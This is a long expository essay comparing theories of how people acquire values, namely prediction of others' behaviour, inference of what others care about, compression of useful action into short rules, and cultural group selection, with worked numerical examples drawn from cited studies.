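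The theory also seems to reintroduce something like reward. The 2024 version assumes that the network's choices already reflect fairly sensible and stable preferences. The music lover, too, remembers listening *happily*, and something must have made those evenings happy. A defender of the theory could answer that she inferred her happiness from the situation, as people sometimes do, but she would then need a reason to infer happiness rather than boredom.

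The complaint that reward theories take tastes as given is fair against much of economics but weaker against Rigoli's account, in which people learn most of their reward function. Reward theories also have an explanation for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain whose release resembles the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Pattern completion suggests no obvious role for dopamine, a point conceded in the 2024 version.

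### Values as concepts in language

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, proposed an account in 2023 that combines prediction with reward. He argued that values are mostly concepts people learn through language. A child learns what "fair" means much as she learns what "chair" means, by predicting how people talk, and she needs no reward to do so. But people use "fair" near words like "good" and "right", which already feel pleasant to her. Her brain's reward system extends that feeling to fairness, and she begins to want it.

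Innate drives only loosely determine the values a person learns. They take over when someone is starving or freezing, but a person who is fed and warm still has many choices that these drives don't settle. Millidge thinks people make those choices based on their idea of what they should do, which comes from their culture. If so, cultural values should be strongest where life is comfortable and weaken when following them puts basic needs at risk.

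Millidge's account also suggests why unrelated political opinions tend to go together. If a voter likes low taxes and constantly hears people praise low taxes and gun ownership together, she comes to associate the two more closely, and some of her liking for low taxes spreads to gun ownership. Propaganda could work the same way, by repetition alone.

One objection is that well-fed people still have strong innate drives, above all for status. Millidge accepts that status is rewarding in itself, but replies that culture determines what earns it. A monk may gain it by fasting and a banker by giving expensive dinners. This reply is reasonable, but it ties values to drives more tightly than "loose" suggests, since the monk's fasting would depend on the admiration. Millidge presents the account as speculation and expects many of its details to be wrong.

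### Inferring what others care about

A learner could also use prediction to find out what other people value and then adopt some of it. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a model of a child who does this. It deals with one kind of value, how much a person cares about the welfare of others:

U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (sum over other people of α × their welfare)

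U is how good an outcome is to the person choosing. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about others compared with herself, and α is the weight she gives each other person. Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone she might meet, so the weights come from a few general principles, such as caring about kin, about one's own group, about people who return favours, or about everybody. Suppose someone gives kin a weight of 0.5, her group 0.2 and people in general 0.1. Her sister falls under all three, so her weight is their sum, 0.8, while a foreign stranger's is 0.1. A separate term, φ, covers personal attachments that don't follow from any of these principles.

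The child can't see these weights, so she infers them from what people do. If a man gives up a day's pay to help his cousin but wouldn't do so for a stranger, he probably puts a high weight on kin. She also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so she can learn something about members she has never met from a few observations. In a simulated society of 20 people, the learner saw mostly the choices of her own family and group. She soon estimated their weights well but remained unsure about outsiders.

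Knowing what others value doesn't yet give her values of her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that she moves her weights towards those of the people she cares about, by making this sum as small as possible:

sum over people of α × (her weights − their weights)²

For fixed α, the solution is an average in which the people the child cares about most count most. She starts with a strong attachment to one caregiver and takes on that person's weights. If the caregiver values the whole group, the child begins to value its members too, and their weights then influence hers. She ends up almost a copy of her caregiver if the attachment is strong enough, and close to the group's average if it is weak.

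Averaging can't produce a value that nobody had before, so the model includes a second process, in which people adjust their principles to fit their feelings. Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and this fondness conflicts with principles that treat Jim as if he doesn't matter. Huck could resolve the conflict by caring about more people in general. In simulations that began with narrow principles, broad ones took over within three generations if a quarter of the people in each generation formed a new attachment to someone at random. When people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often, broad principles took about ten generations to take over. Without the second process, principles hardly changed at all. Hatred could also narrow a person's concern.

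These results come from simulated people, not real children. The model also makes the child's task easier by leaving out people who act kindly to protect their reputations. Unlike Leibo and colleagues' theory, it keeps a reward function, but the child acquires hers through inference and attachment. Even praise and punishment work as evidence. A scolding shows the child what the scolder cares about, and she comes to care about it too if she cares about the scolder.

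### Three learners in one village

An example with invented numbers shows how the three objectives differ. In a village, 90% of people share food with a neighbour who has none. The giver loses 2 by sharing and gains 3 from onlookers' approval, and the neighbour gains 6 from the meal. Later, only 20% share and nobody approves of it any more, but the giver still loses 2 by sharing.

| Learner | When watched | When alone | After the village changes |
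|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | shares, for a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 | keeps the food, since sharing would bring −2 | stops sharing once approval stops |
| Predictor | shares about 90% of the time | does what she thinks people like her do alone | drifts towards sharing 20% of the time |
| Inferrer | shares | shares if she cares enough about the neighbour | depends on whose values she has adopted |

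The reward learner in the table has no internal model of social reward. If she had one, like the learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation, she might keep sharing when alone.

What people gain or lose by sharing affects the predictor's choice only through its effect on what others do. Her behaviour when alone is the hardest to predict, because she has rarely seen what others do when nobody is looking and has to rely on what they say. If the villagers tell stories about people who shared in secret, she will probably share, and if they joke about the ham at the back of the cupboard, she probably won't. After the village changes, her old observations slow her adjustment. Suppose she has seen 100 decisions under the old custom, of which 90 were to share, and then sees 100 under the new one, of which 20 were to share. If she gives every observation equal weight, she now shares (90 + 20)/200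 = 55% of the time, far more than her neighbours. After 400 observations under the new custom, she still shares 34% of the time. Leibo and colleagues' predictor could change faster if someone told her that people no longer share.

The inferrer can learn little about anyone's values from watching people share in public, because approval is worth more than the food and even a completely selfish villager shares there. But suppose she has also seen her mother leave food at a neighbour's door at night, infers that her mother's γ is 0.4, and adopts the same γ. When she is alone (taking α as 1), sharing is worth 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 to her, so she shares. She would do so with any γ above 0.25.

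After the change, she infers that her neighbours' γ is only 0.1. If her mother counts three times as much to her as all the neighbours together, her own γ moves to (3 × 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.325, and she goes on sharing. If the neighbours count three times as much as her mother, her γ falls to 0.175 and she stops. So in this model, two children in the same village can end up with different values because they care most about different people.

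### Hunger and the culture that was already there

A learner whose only objective was to predict what she saw and heard would say "I'm hungry" when people usually say it, such as just before lunch, whether or not her own stomach was empty. She would learn to ignore any internal signal of hunger, because it wouldn't help her predict what anyone else was about to do.

One reply is that Alice's body is part of what she has to predict. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* includes bodily sensations in the workspace, and "Alice is hungry" helps to predict what Alice will do. This works once Alice already eats when she is hungry, but something has to start that pattern. Newborn babies suck and cry without having learned to, so innate behaviour might be enough to start it, without any innate reward. But the reply then depends on innate behaviour that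 the theory doesn't describe.

A child who learns by predicting also needs something to direct her attention to what is worth predicting, because a dripping tap is much easier to predict than her mother's face. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues that innate signals steer each species towards what it needs to learn, so that children attend to the faces, voices and behaviour of other people while young squirrels attend to acorns. If that is right, children may do most of their learning through prediction, but innate drives strongly influence what they learn about. *I Know I Should*, an outline of a 2025 symposium by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, says it is unclear whether people learn norms with general abilities or with abilities specific to norms.

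The same outline also describes an answer to why someone who predicts that people like her will share should then share herself. The psychologist Jordan Theriault and colleagues suggest that a person who gives up her own goals for a while and becomes predictable can more easily learn about others and influence them, which gives her a motive to do what they expect. However, influence over other people sounds like something she wants, as a reward theorist would point out.

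The larger objection is that the theory starts from people who already have a culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it explains less about how culture began or how children develop before they acquire it. A language model can predict that hungry people eat and that proud people resent insults because the people who wrote its text were hungry and proud. Rewards may have shaped this whole pattern of behavior before the model learned to predict it.

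Leibo and colleagues can fairly answer that every child is born into a culture that other people made. A theory of how she takes on its values needn't explain where they came from, just as a theory of how children learn English needn't explain the origin of English. This answer defends prediction as an account of how values pass from one person to the next, but it doesn't explain why the culture contains these values and not others.

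### Observations that would separate the objectives

Some existing evidence favours prediction over simple reward. People come to like things just because they have encountered them often, and they tend to judge common behaviour as more moral. The experiment with the invented Squarefaces also supports prediction, as does the traffic-light experiment, in which most people waited without any threat of a penalty. But a learner with an internal model of approval might have waited too, and so might someone who inferred that the experimenters cared about the rule.

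A better experiment would change how common an action is while keeping its rewards the same. Researchers could truthfully tell newcomers to a workplace that most of their colleagues give part of a bonus to charity, in private and without anyone approving or disapproving. If newcomers acquire values by learning to predict what others do, they should then give more, whereas learning from rewards alone shouldn't have this effect. If they instead infer what their colleagues value, they should give more when they think the colleagues care about the charity, but not when they learn that the colleagues give only to reduce their taxes.

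The opposite experiment would reward something that almost nobody does. If people privately discovered that an unusual habit was pleasant and kept it up for years in a culture that never mentioned it, reward would explain this better than prediction. Leibo and colleagues allow for such trial-and-error learning but expect it to play a small part in what people do.

Researchers could separate the predictor from the inferrer by studying children who love someone very unlike themselves. A boy might adore his grandmother, who grew up in another country and has values that none of his friends share. If he asks what someone like him does, he should follow his friends. If he moves towards the values of the people he loves, he should follow her, even in situations where he has never seen her act. Scolding could also separate the inferrer from a reward learner. A reward learner responds to how unpleasant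 a scolding is, whereas an inferrer should change his values more after a mild word from his grandmother than after a stranger's shouting.

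## The view that values are short summaries of useful action

A child who learns by predicting the people around her will pick up whatever values they have. Another view tries to explain why they have those values. It holds that useful behaviour is too detailed to teach in full, so people pass on short guides that keep most of the benefit, and learners come to value the guides for their own sake.

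Suppose a woman has run a market stall for fifty years. She knows which customers will pay later, when a small lie saves a sale and when it loses her a regular customer. She can't teach her granddaughter all of this, because it would take too long and neither of them could remember every case. So she says, "Don't cheat people." The advice is sometimes wrong, but it keeps most of what the fifty years taught her. Stallholders with such a rule do better than those who have no rule or who half remember a complicated one, so more people copy them. The girl learns the rule without the cases behind it, so she can't check it against them, and in time she comes to feel that cheating is bad in itself.

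Most of this view is plausible, and parts of it have some support from models and experiments. The weakest part is the last step, from short rules to values, because being short isn't enough to make a rule a value.

### Describing a task by its aim

Computer science has a similar idea, stated precisely. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how a program could infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They wanted the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

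The Gradient's example is driving. A complete policy would have to specify what to do at every speed, on every road and with every arrangement of other cars. The reward function might need only a few numbers, for arriving soon, hitting nobody and not frightening the passengers. The reward function is also more useful than the policy when conditions change. If a bridge closes, a driver who knows the purpose of the trip can find another route, which a driver who has only memorised the turns can't do.

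But the reward function is short only because it leaves the learner to work out what to do, which requires knowing how cars behave and having time to plan. "Brake when the light turns red" is more useful to a beginner than "value human life". The short wording can also be misleading, because it may rely on knowledge of the culture. Someone who grew up in a place knows what "be polite" means there, but a foreigner would need a long explanation.

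*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no description of this kind. A Markov reward function scores each action by the present situation alone, not the past. Suppose a boy may support either of two football teams as long as he never switches. Over two Saturdays, he can stay loyal in two ways and switch in two ways. Whatever scores we give to cheering for each team on each day, the two ways of switching have the same combined total as the two ways of staying. If both ways of staying score equally, at least one way of switching must score at least as high. The scores can't express loyalty unless we add the boy's past choices to the situation, which makes the description longer. Promises, gratitude and revenge also depend on the past, so Ng and Russell's phrase fits some values better than others.

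### When a short rule is worth its mistakes

An example with invented numbers shows when a summary is better than a full list of instructions. A mother wants to teach her son when to share food. The right choice depends on six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the other person is from the village, whether he is ill and whether food is scarce. That makes 2⁶ = 64 possible situations. A full list needs one yes or no for each, so it takes 64 bits.

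The mother could instead teach a rule that uses one fact, such as "share with villagers and not with outsiders". There are 12 such rules, since she can choose any of the six facts and point the rule either way, and picking one out of 12 takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Suppose her rule gives the wrong answer in 4 of the 64 situations. If we measure the cost of a mistake in bits, meaning the effort of teaching and remembering one more yes or no, the rule is better as long as

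3.6 + 4 × (cost of a mistake) < 64

which is true if a mistake costs less than about 15 bits.

Suppose that one of the four mistakes is deadly, because the villager in that situation has a fever that spreads through shared meals. The situation comes up in one lifetime in a hundred, but a death counts as a loss of 100,000 bits, so the average loss from the mistake is 1,000 bits. The loss from each of the other mistakes is 2 bits.

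| What the mother teaches | Bits to teach | Mistakes | Total cost if every mistake costs 2 | Total cost if one is deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| "Share with villagers" | 3.6 | 4 | 11.6 | 1,009.6 |
| The same rule, with the deadly situation as an exception | 9.6 | 3 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| "Share only with villagers who are well" | 6.9 | 18 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

The deadly mistake makes the simple rule far worse than the full list. The best advice is now the rule plus one exception, which takes another 6 bits because the mother must specify which of the 64 situations she means. But she can teach the exception only if she knows about it. If the situation comes up in one lifetime in a hundred, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that nobody in a line of ten people has met it. A mother who knows only that a sick guest once killed a family might refuse to share with anyone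 who is ill. That rule is wrong in 18 of the 64 situations and is hard on the sick, but it still does better than the full list. When a few mistakes are very harmful, we should therefore expect short rules to forbid much more than the danger requires.

The simple rule does well here only because useful behaviour follows a pattern. If coin tosses had decided the right answer in each of the 64 situations, even the best of the 12 rules would typically get about 25 wrong. So compression should produce useful values only in parts of life that are regular enough to summarise.

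People do seem to learn better when their goals have such a pattern. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. After a correct answer, they saw an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled as the goal. People learned fairly well when a block had one goal image, and steadily worse as the number increased to four, although only one goal mattered on each trial.

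That could just mean that people mix up several images. A second experiment therefore kept the number of images the same and changed only the pattern. The images were eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks one feature was enough to recognise a goal (for example, all the goals were solid), while in others participants had to combine all three. The 51 participants included in the analysis learned the keys better when one feature was enough, though nobody had told them to look for a rule. They also recognised the same goals faster when these came back later, taking 316 milliseconds on average compared with 422 before, and the gain was larger when one feature was enough.

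Molinaro and Collins explain this by working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A simple rule for recognising success moves into long-term memory and frees working memory for learning what to do. This supports the claim that people look for short descriptions of what counts as good. It is weaker evidence about values, because the participants pursued those goals for less than an hour and only at an experimenter's request.

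### How a summary becomes an end

In *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), Rigoli tries to supply the missing step with a theory that predates the one about innate incentives. It sorts values into three layers. Basic values are innate incentives, which in this version include other people's admiration. Contextual values are things that lead to basic ones in a particular place. Ultimate values are general rules or aims that work across many places, such as "do not lie" or "conquer land". Rigoli proposes that the brain considers several possible ultimate values, estimates how much each would bring in basic values over a lifetime, and picks the best. The person then pursues it as an end, unaware of where it came from.

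Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between conquest, philosophy and luxury. Each aim leads to a different action on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square, and Rigoli assigns each action a probability of reward. If Alexander pursues conquest, he charges on the battlefield (0.9), rallies the nobles in the palace (0.4) and parades in the square (0.9). If he expects to spend equal time in all three places, conquest averages 0.73, compared with 0.37 for both philosophy and luxury. So he chooses conquest, and pursues it even in the palace, where drinking has a higher probability of reward (0.6).

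With the same numbers, Alexander would average (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8 if he chose the best action in each place separately. With a single aim he averages 0.73, about 92% as much, but he never has to think about which place he is in. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to have ultimate values because these values make choices much easier. For example, someone who holds the value "do not lie" doesn't have to work out whether a particular lie would benefit them.

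Rigoli calls this evolutionary argument a speculation, and it explains why a person would *use* a general rule more convincingly than why she would care about it. To explain why she would care, Rigoli relies on conditioned reinforcement, as in the rats that kept pressing for the sugar-water cue, so the compression view depends on the reward view. Also, someone who follows a rule to save effort should be more willing to break it when she has plenty of time to think and a lot at stake. If she still refuses to lie then, saving effort can't be her only reason.

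The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), describes the change from rule to end in itself as a ladder. Everyone has to solve problems that even scholars find hard, such as what to eat or how to keep people from robbing each other. Few people can work out the answers, so most rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, from instinct or culture. These begin as feelings. People then explain the feelings by some invisible essence, and eventually value the essence for itself.

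| Problem | Working it out | Feeling | Essence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | counting calories and nutrients | hunger or fullness | some foods are "healthy" in themselves | eating organic food even where it has no measurable benefit |
| Crime | finding out what deters people | anger at being wronged | a crime puts the world out of balance | wrongdoers should suffer even if it prevents nothing |
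| Sex | estimating a partner's risk of disease | disgust | purity | promiscuity is wrong even when it is safe |
| Land | looking for food and shelter | calm among plants | "Nature" | wild places should survive whether or not people benefit |

According to Alexander, many disagreements about values are between people on different rungs. One person asks whether a prison sentence will deter burglars, and another asks whether they deserve it. Most people move up and down the ladder depending on the subject. Alexander cites studies, which he considers preliminary, in which liberals, who usually care less about obeying authority, were much more willing to endorse obedience when the leader ran an environmental campaign. If the studies are right, respect for authority is still partly a means for many of the people who profess it.

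Alexander gives two reasons to be cautious about dropping such values once people can work out the answer themselves. The first is that working it out often goes wrong. Doctors once designed a liquid diet, meant to be complete, to feed patients through their veins, and some patients developed a strange form of diabetes and died. The liquid contained no chromium, which nobody had known to be essential because any ordinary diet contains enough of it. People who simply ate "proper food" had been safe. The second reason is that nearly every value began as a summary of useful action. The wish to relieve suffering may have begun as a way of making allies, and few people would give it up if they learned this.

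The ladder describes well how a value can last after the reason for it has gone, but the histories are guesses. It is easy to find a useful purpose for almost any value after the fact. If a code of sexual purity summarised the risk of disease, for example, it should have been as strict with men as with women, since either can infect the other. Alexander notes that the codes mostly served men. Men's wish to be sure who their children were would explain that better, and the table could then list the same feeling and value next to a different problem.

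Several shorter proposals on internet forums develop the idea in different ways. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* suggests that values start as heuristics that reliably make experience more pleasant in the long run, and that they are also selected for sounding good in company. Ngo's *Value systematization*, written about AI, describes how a learner might come to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Similarly, a person who was kind to her sister and then to her neighbours might conclude that she had valued everybody's happiness all along. The broader value is shorter to state, but it can require things that no longer help her or anyone she knows, so compressing a value further can make it less useful to the person who holds it.

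Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that people usually come to value things that are easy to form a concept of. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, yet hardly anyone values genetic success for its own sake. Pope's explanation is that our ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them valued it and selection had no such people to favour. A commenter, Wei Dai, objected that many people value doing what is right, although even professional philosophers can't agree on what that means. Pope could reply that "right" is an easy word to learn even if nobody can define it. But that reply would separate being easy to learn from being useful, and the compression view needs values to be both.

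### What a chain of learners can pass on

So far the examples have had one teacher and one learner. Over many generations each person passes on a summary of a summary, and small losses can add up. Engineers study such losses with rate-distortion theory, which asks how good a message can be if only so much information gets through:

D(R) = min E[d(X, X̂)], subject to I(X; X̂) ≤ R

X is what the teacher believes, and X̂ is what the learner receives. The function d measures the damage done by receiving X̂ instead of X, and E means the average. I(X; X̂) is the amount of information about X that reaches the learner, in bits, and R is the limit on it. D(R) is the smallest average damage that any way of summarising can achieve within that limit. In the food-sharing example, X would be the full list of 64 answers and d would be the damage done by the mistakes. The formula makes the compression argument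 exact. It also shows how much the quality of a summary depends on d, and so on how well the teacher judges which losses matter.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated what happens when such summaries pass down a chain. Their task is like guessing the mix of colours in an urn that holds 70% red, 20% blue and 10% green balls. Each learner draws one ball and adds one to the count for its colour. A learner in the first generation starts with a count of one for each colour, so if she draws red, her counts go from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and she estimates that half of the balls are red. She then sends the best summary of her counts that fits within a limit on the number of bits, and a learner in the next generation starts from what he receives. Sending the counts exactly would take about 13 bits.

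If each person could pass on more than about 10 bits, the chain learned almost as well as one with perfect communication. Between 7.5 and 10 bits, learners often got worse for a few generations, then improved, then leveled off. Below about 7 bits, they ended up worse than the first generation and never recovered. Chains that could pass on two or three bits did worse after 20 generations than chains that could pass on nothing.

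A summary can harm a learner because he trusts it. When the teacher can pass on zero bits, every learner starts from the same counts, usually (4, 4, 4), which represent a fairly firm belief that the colours are equally common. After drawing a red ball, he updates only to (5, 4, 4) and thinks that 38% are red. Someone who had been told nothing would have said 50%, which is closer to the truth, so the learner would have done better to ignore his teacher. Prystawski and colleagues expect that animals with so little capacity to communicate would mostly learn alone.

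Moderate limits cause a different problem, because some beliefs hardly ever get through. In a simpler version with two colours, learners could reliably pass on the counts (1, 4) but almost never (5, 3), and nobody ended up with (5, 5), whatever the teacher believed. If moral advice works similarly, a grandmother might easily pass on the belief that outsiders cheat, but fail to pass on the belief, based on meeting many of them, that they cheat slightly more often than her own group does.

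Prystawski and colleagues also prove a general limit. Suppose the truth is one of N equally likely possibilities. Then the chance that the chain ends up with the wrong one satisfies

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N

where I is the smaller of two totals, the information passed along the chain and the information the learners started with or found out for themselves. For example, if there are 1,024 possible codes of conduct and I is 4 bits, the chain gets the wrong one at least 1 − 5/10 = 50% of the time. The formula works in both directions. A chain that passes on nothing can't learn however long it is, and a chain with perfect communication can't learn either if its members only repeat what they heard. Families that teach an old rule word for word and never test it would be in that second position.

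These results qualify the compression argument more than they support it. Limited capacity forces people to summarise, but it doesn't make the summaries useful, and tight limits made them worse than useless. The learners also passed on beliefs about facts, not values. A learner who inherits a false belief about an urn can correct it by drawing more balls, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for someone who inherits the belief that cheating is bad in itself. Learners could make up for some of the lost capacity when they chose successful members of the previous generation as their teachers, so useful summaries may need selection by results as well as compression.

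### Copying actions or working out aims

Watching someone can teach a learner a policy, a belief about means or a value, as with the girl who saw her mother return the extra change. *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022) includes a fourth possibility, that the learner infers only how useful the other person finds each action. A boy who watches his aunt salt her fish can copy the action, infer that she thinks salt keeps fish from rotting, or infer what she ultimately cares about, such as not wasting food. He can also infer just that she finds salting more useful than drying, and conclude that salting is better.

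Copying his aunt takes the boy almost no thought, but it helps him only with salting fish. Working out what she cares about takes much more, but he can then apply it to bread, or to a winter when there is no salt. Wu, Vélez and Cushman propose that people are such good social learners because they choose between these methods by weighing the effort each takes against its benefits, and can turn what they learn by one method into the kind of knowledge another gives. The boy might copy now and work out the reason years later. On this account, a learner can also form a value, as a summary of useful action, that the teacher never held. Perhaps his aunt salted fish only because her own mother did, and he becomes the first in the family to value thrift.

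If the account is right, what people pass on should depend on how fast their world changes. A procedure keeps working in a stable world, so teaching it takes little effort and is enough, but in a changing world the learner needs to know what the procedure was for. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* reaches this conclusion with evolutionary models in which the rate of change determines which kind of learning succeeds. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, then tested it on small chains of people who left instructions for each other. Chains in a stable world more often passed on procedures, while chains in a varying world more often passed on which outcomes were valuable and what caused them.

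This is some of the best evidence for the view, since people adjusted the form of their advice to what would be useful. The view also makes the awkward prediction that traditional societies that changed little for centuries taught mostly procedures, with few values behind them. Values as ends should be most common where life is unpredictable.

A more direct test found no evidence that people weigh costs and benefits when choosing between social learning strategies. In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman had 226 people play a fishing game with three boats, each of which mostly caught one kind of fish. Only one kind was valuable at any time, and it changed every six or seven days of the game. Players didn't know which kind was valuable, but they could watch a mentor who knew and always chose the best boat available.

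The experimenters arranged some rounds so that copying the mentor and working out his aim would lead to different choices. Suppose trout are valuable, and that boat A catches them 80% of the time, boat B 20% and boat C never. The mentor chooses B over C, then A over C, then B over C again. The player must now choose between A and B. A player who copies takes B, which the mentor chose twice, including the last time, while a player who has worked out that he wants trout takes A.

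On "festival days" the valuable fish were worth ten times as much. In simulations of this game, working out the mentor's aim earned more than the other method, so if it also takes more effort, players should have done it more often on festival days. But the stakes had no detectable effect, and players made the choice that fitted the mentor's aim 62% of the time overall. A statistical model that allowed each player a mixture of both methods gave the aim a weight of 0.64 on ordinary days and 0.63 on festival days.

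Levy and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the aim was too easy to work out. The players knew which boat caught which fish, so they only had to guess what the mentor wanted, and people may do that without effort. If so, the result doesn't refute the trade-off, since a harder game might still reveal it. But it weakens one reason for thinking that people need short summaries of each other's aims. If guessing what someone wants takes almost no effort in simple cases, the hard part of learning is probably finding out how to get it.

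Learners may not even need to guess what an expert wants or knows. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners that made no such guesses while looking for rewards on a ten-by-ten grid with walls. For the first ten rounds, an expert who knew the grid moved alongside them, and for the next ten they were alone. Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others added a small bonus to any move they had seen the expert make, much as a child might find a toy more attractive after an older child has picked it up.

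Most of these learners came to rate the moves more like the expert did than learners that had been alone from the start. Those that also planned with a mental map of the grid developed maps more like the expert's too. When the experimenters swapped two of the rewards, the learners with a map recovered. The exception was a learner with no map that only followed the expert around. It did well while the expert was there, but its performance collapsed afterwards because it had never learned what was good about the places it had visited.

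The result suggests that a boy could come to share many of his aunt's judgements by spending time in her kitchen, without either of them summarising anything. But in these simulations "value" means how useful a move is for reaching a reward, and the rewards were the same for everyone from the start. The learners picked up ways to reach rewards from the expert, but they couldn't have picked up new goals. Keßler and colleagues also didn't compare their learners with any that did infer the expert's aims, and they haven't yet tested people.

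### Many aims behind one behaviour

A learner who does try to work out someone's aims faces a problem central to Ng and Russell's paper, which is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If we double all the numbers in the aunt's reward function, she makes the same choices. If we set them all to zero, every action is as good as any other, so salting fish is still among the best things she could do. She would also salt fish whether she hated waste, wanted to impress the neighbours or liked the taste.

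To choose between reward functions that fit the observed behaviour, Ng and Russell suggest picking the one that makes that behaviour stand out most clearly from the alternatives. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but the rule is chosen for convenience and isn't guaranteed to find the person's real aims. Even if the reward function is the shortest description of a task, as they say, a learner who sees only behaviour can't tell which reward function the teacher was using.

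People have an advantage over Ng and Russell's program. A boy knows from his own experience that food tastes good and admiration is pleasant, so he can rule out most of the possibilities immediately. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post about AI, argues that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that an observer would otherwise need an unreasonable number of examples to learn what people value. Its author is confident of the argument's direction but not of the numbers. If the argument is right, people differ in only a limited number of ways, and a child has far less to work out.

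More examples still won't help where two aims always lead to the same action. The boy could watch his aunt salt a thousand fish without learning whether she cares about waste or about the neighbours, unless he saw her on a day when the neighbours were away. He can ask her, and people do tell children what matters. But they often don't say whether something is good in itself or only as a means to something else, and experiments in which people pass advice along a chain suggest that warnings can turn into prohibitions.

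When the behaviour and the advice leave a gap, the boy has to fill it with whatever seems most natural to him, and the next learner does the same with what the boy passes on. After enough generations, the value could depend more on what learners find natural than on what was useful about salting fish. This is consistent with the compression view if the natural guess is also useful. If it isn't, compression explains why the value is simple but not why learners ended up with that particular value.

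## The view that success and competition between groups select values

A short, memorable rule can still disappear if the people who live by it go hungry or lose their land to neighbours who live by a different one. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, leading researchers on cultural evolution, argue that which values last depends on what happens to the people and groups that hold them. People copy those who do well, so successful people's values spread within a group. Groups also compete, and in a process called cultural group selection, a norm that makes a group larger, richer or better at fighting can replace its neighbours' norms.

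The account's logic holds up well, but the field evidence is thinner than its supporters suggest. The account also mainly explains norms, so it needs a further step to explain why people would come to follow any norm for its own sake.

### Copying the successful

Suppose that half of the traders in a town are honest and half cheat. Now and then, each trader compares herself with another at random. If the two trade differently she may switch, and she is more likely to switch if the other trader earns more. Let π₁ be what honest traders earn, π₂ what cheats earn, and β how strongly people respond to a difference. A cheat who looks at an honest trader switches with probability ½[1 + β(π₁ − π₂)], and an honest trader who looks at a cheat switches with probability ½[1 − β(π₁ − π₂)]. If p is the share of honest traders, each of these two comparisons happens in a fraction p(1 − p) of cases, so the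 share changes by the difference:

Δp = βp(1 − p)(π₁ − π₂)

If honest traders earn 12, cheats earn 10 and β is 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Honesty rises from 50% to 55% in one round. Starting from 10%, it gains only 1.8 percentage points, because few cheats happen to look at an honest trader. If cheats earn more than honest traders, honesty declines.

The equation covers only copying, and the values that spread by copying may not be the ones that help people leave more descendants. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, criticises work on cultural group selection because it often fails to distinguish the spread of values by copying from their spread through reproduction.

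### Losing in every village and gaining overall

Under this equation, values that disadvantage their holders become less common, but competition between groups can make up for this. Suppose there are two villages of 1,000 people each. In the first, 80% believe in sharing food with anyone who is hungry, and in the second 20% do. Sharers have less to eat than their neighbours, so fewer people copy them, and the share of believers falls by five percentage points in each village. But sharing also gets the first village through a famine, and its population grows by half while the second village's stays the same.

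| | Sharers before | Sharers after |
|---|---|---|
| First village | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 1,125 of 1,500 (75%) |
| Second village | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,275 of 2,500 (51%) |

The value has become less common in both villages but more common overall, because all the growth took place where it was already common.

If the same thing happens in every generation, the overall share peaks at about 51.5% in the second and is below 50% by the fifth. By then most people live in the first village, where sharing has been declining all along. Migration also weakens competition between the villages by making them more alike. A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage within their group can therefore last only if something stops its decline there.

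### Holding a costly norm in place

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, propose that conformity and punishment do this together. They add a second term to the copying equation:

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)β(π₁ − π₂) + α(2p − 1)]

Here α is the weight people give to conformity, between 0 and 1. The new term is positive when more than half of the group follows the norm and negative when less than half does. Suppose 90% of a village shares food and sharers' lower payoff makes β(π₁ − π₂) equal to −0.2. Sharing survives if α × 0.8 is more than (1 − α) × 0.2, so α must be above 0.2. In a village where only 40% share, conformity would also work against sharing.

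Henrich and Boyd doubt that conformity is strong enough to protect a norm that demands a large sacrifice. They scale payoffs so that the largest possible difference is 1. If nobody punishes, what a person gives up by cooperating is that largest difference, so conformity would need a weight above 0.5 to protect the norm. At that weight, no new practice could spread, however useful it was.

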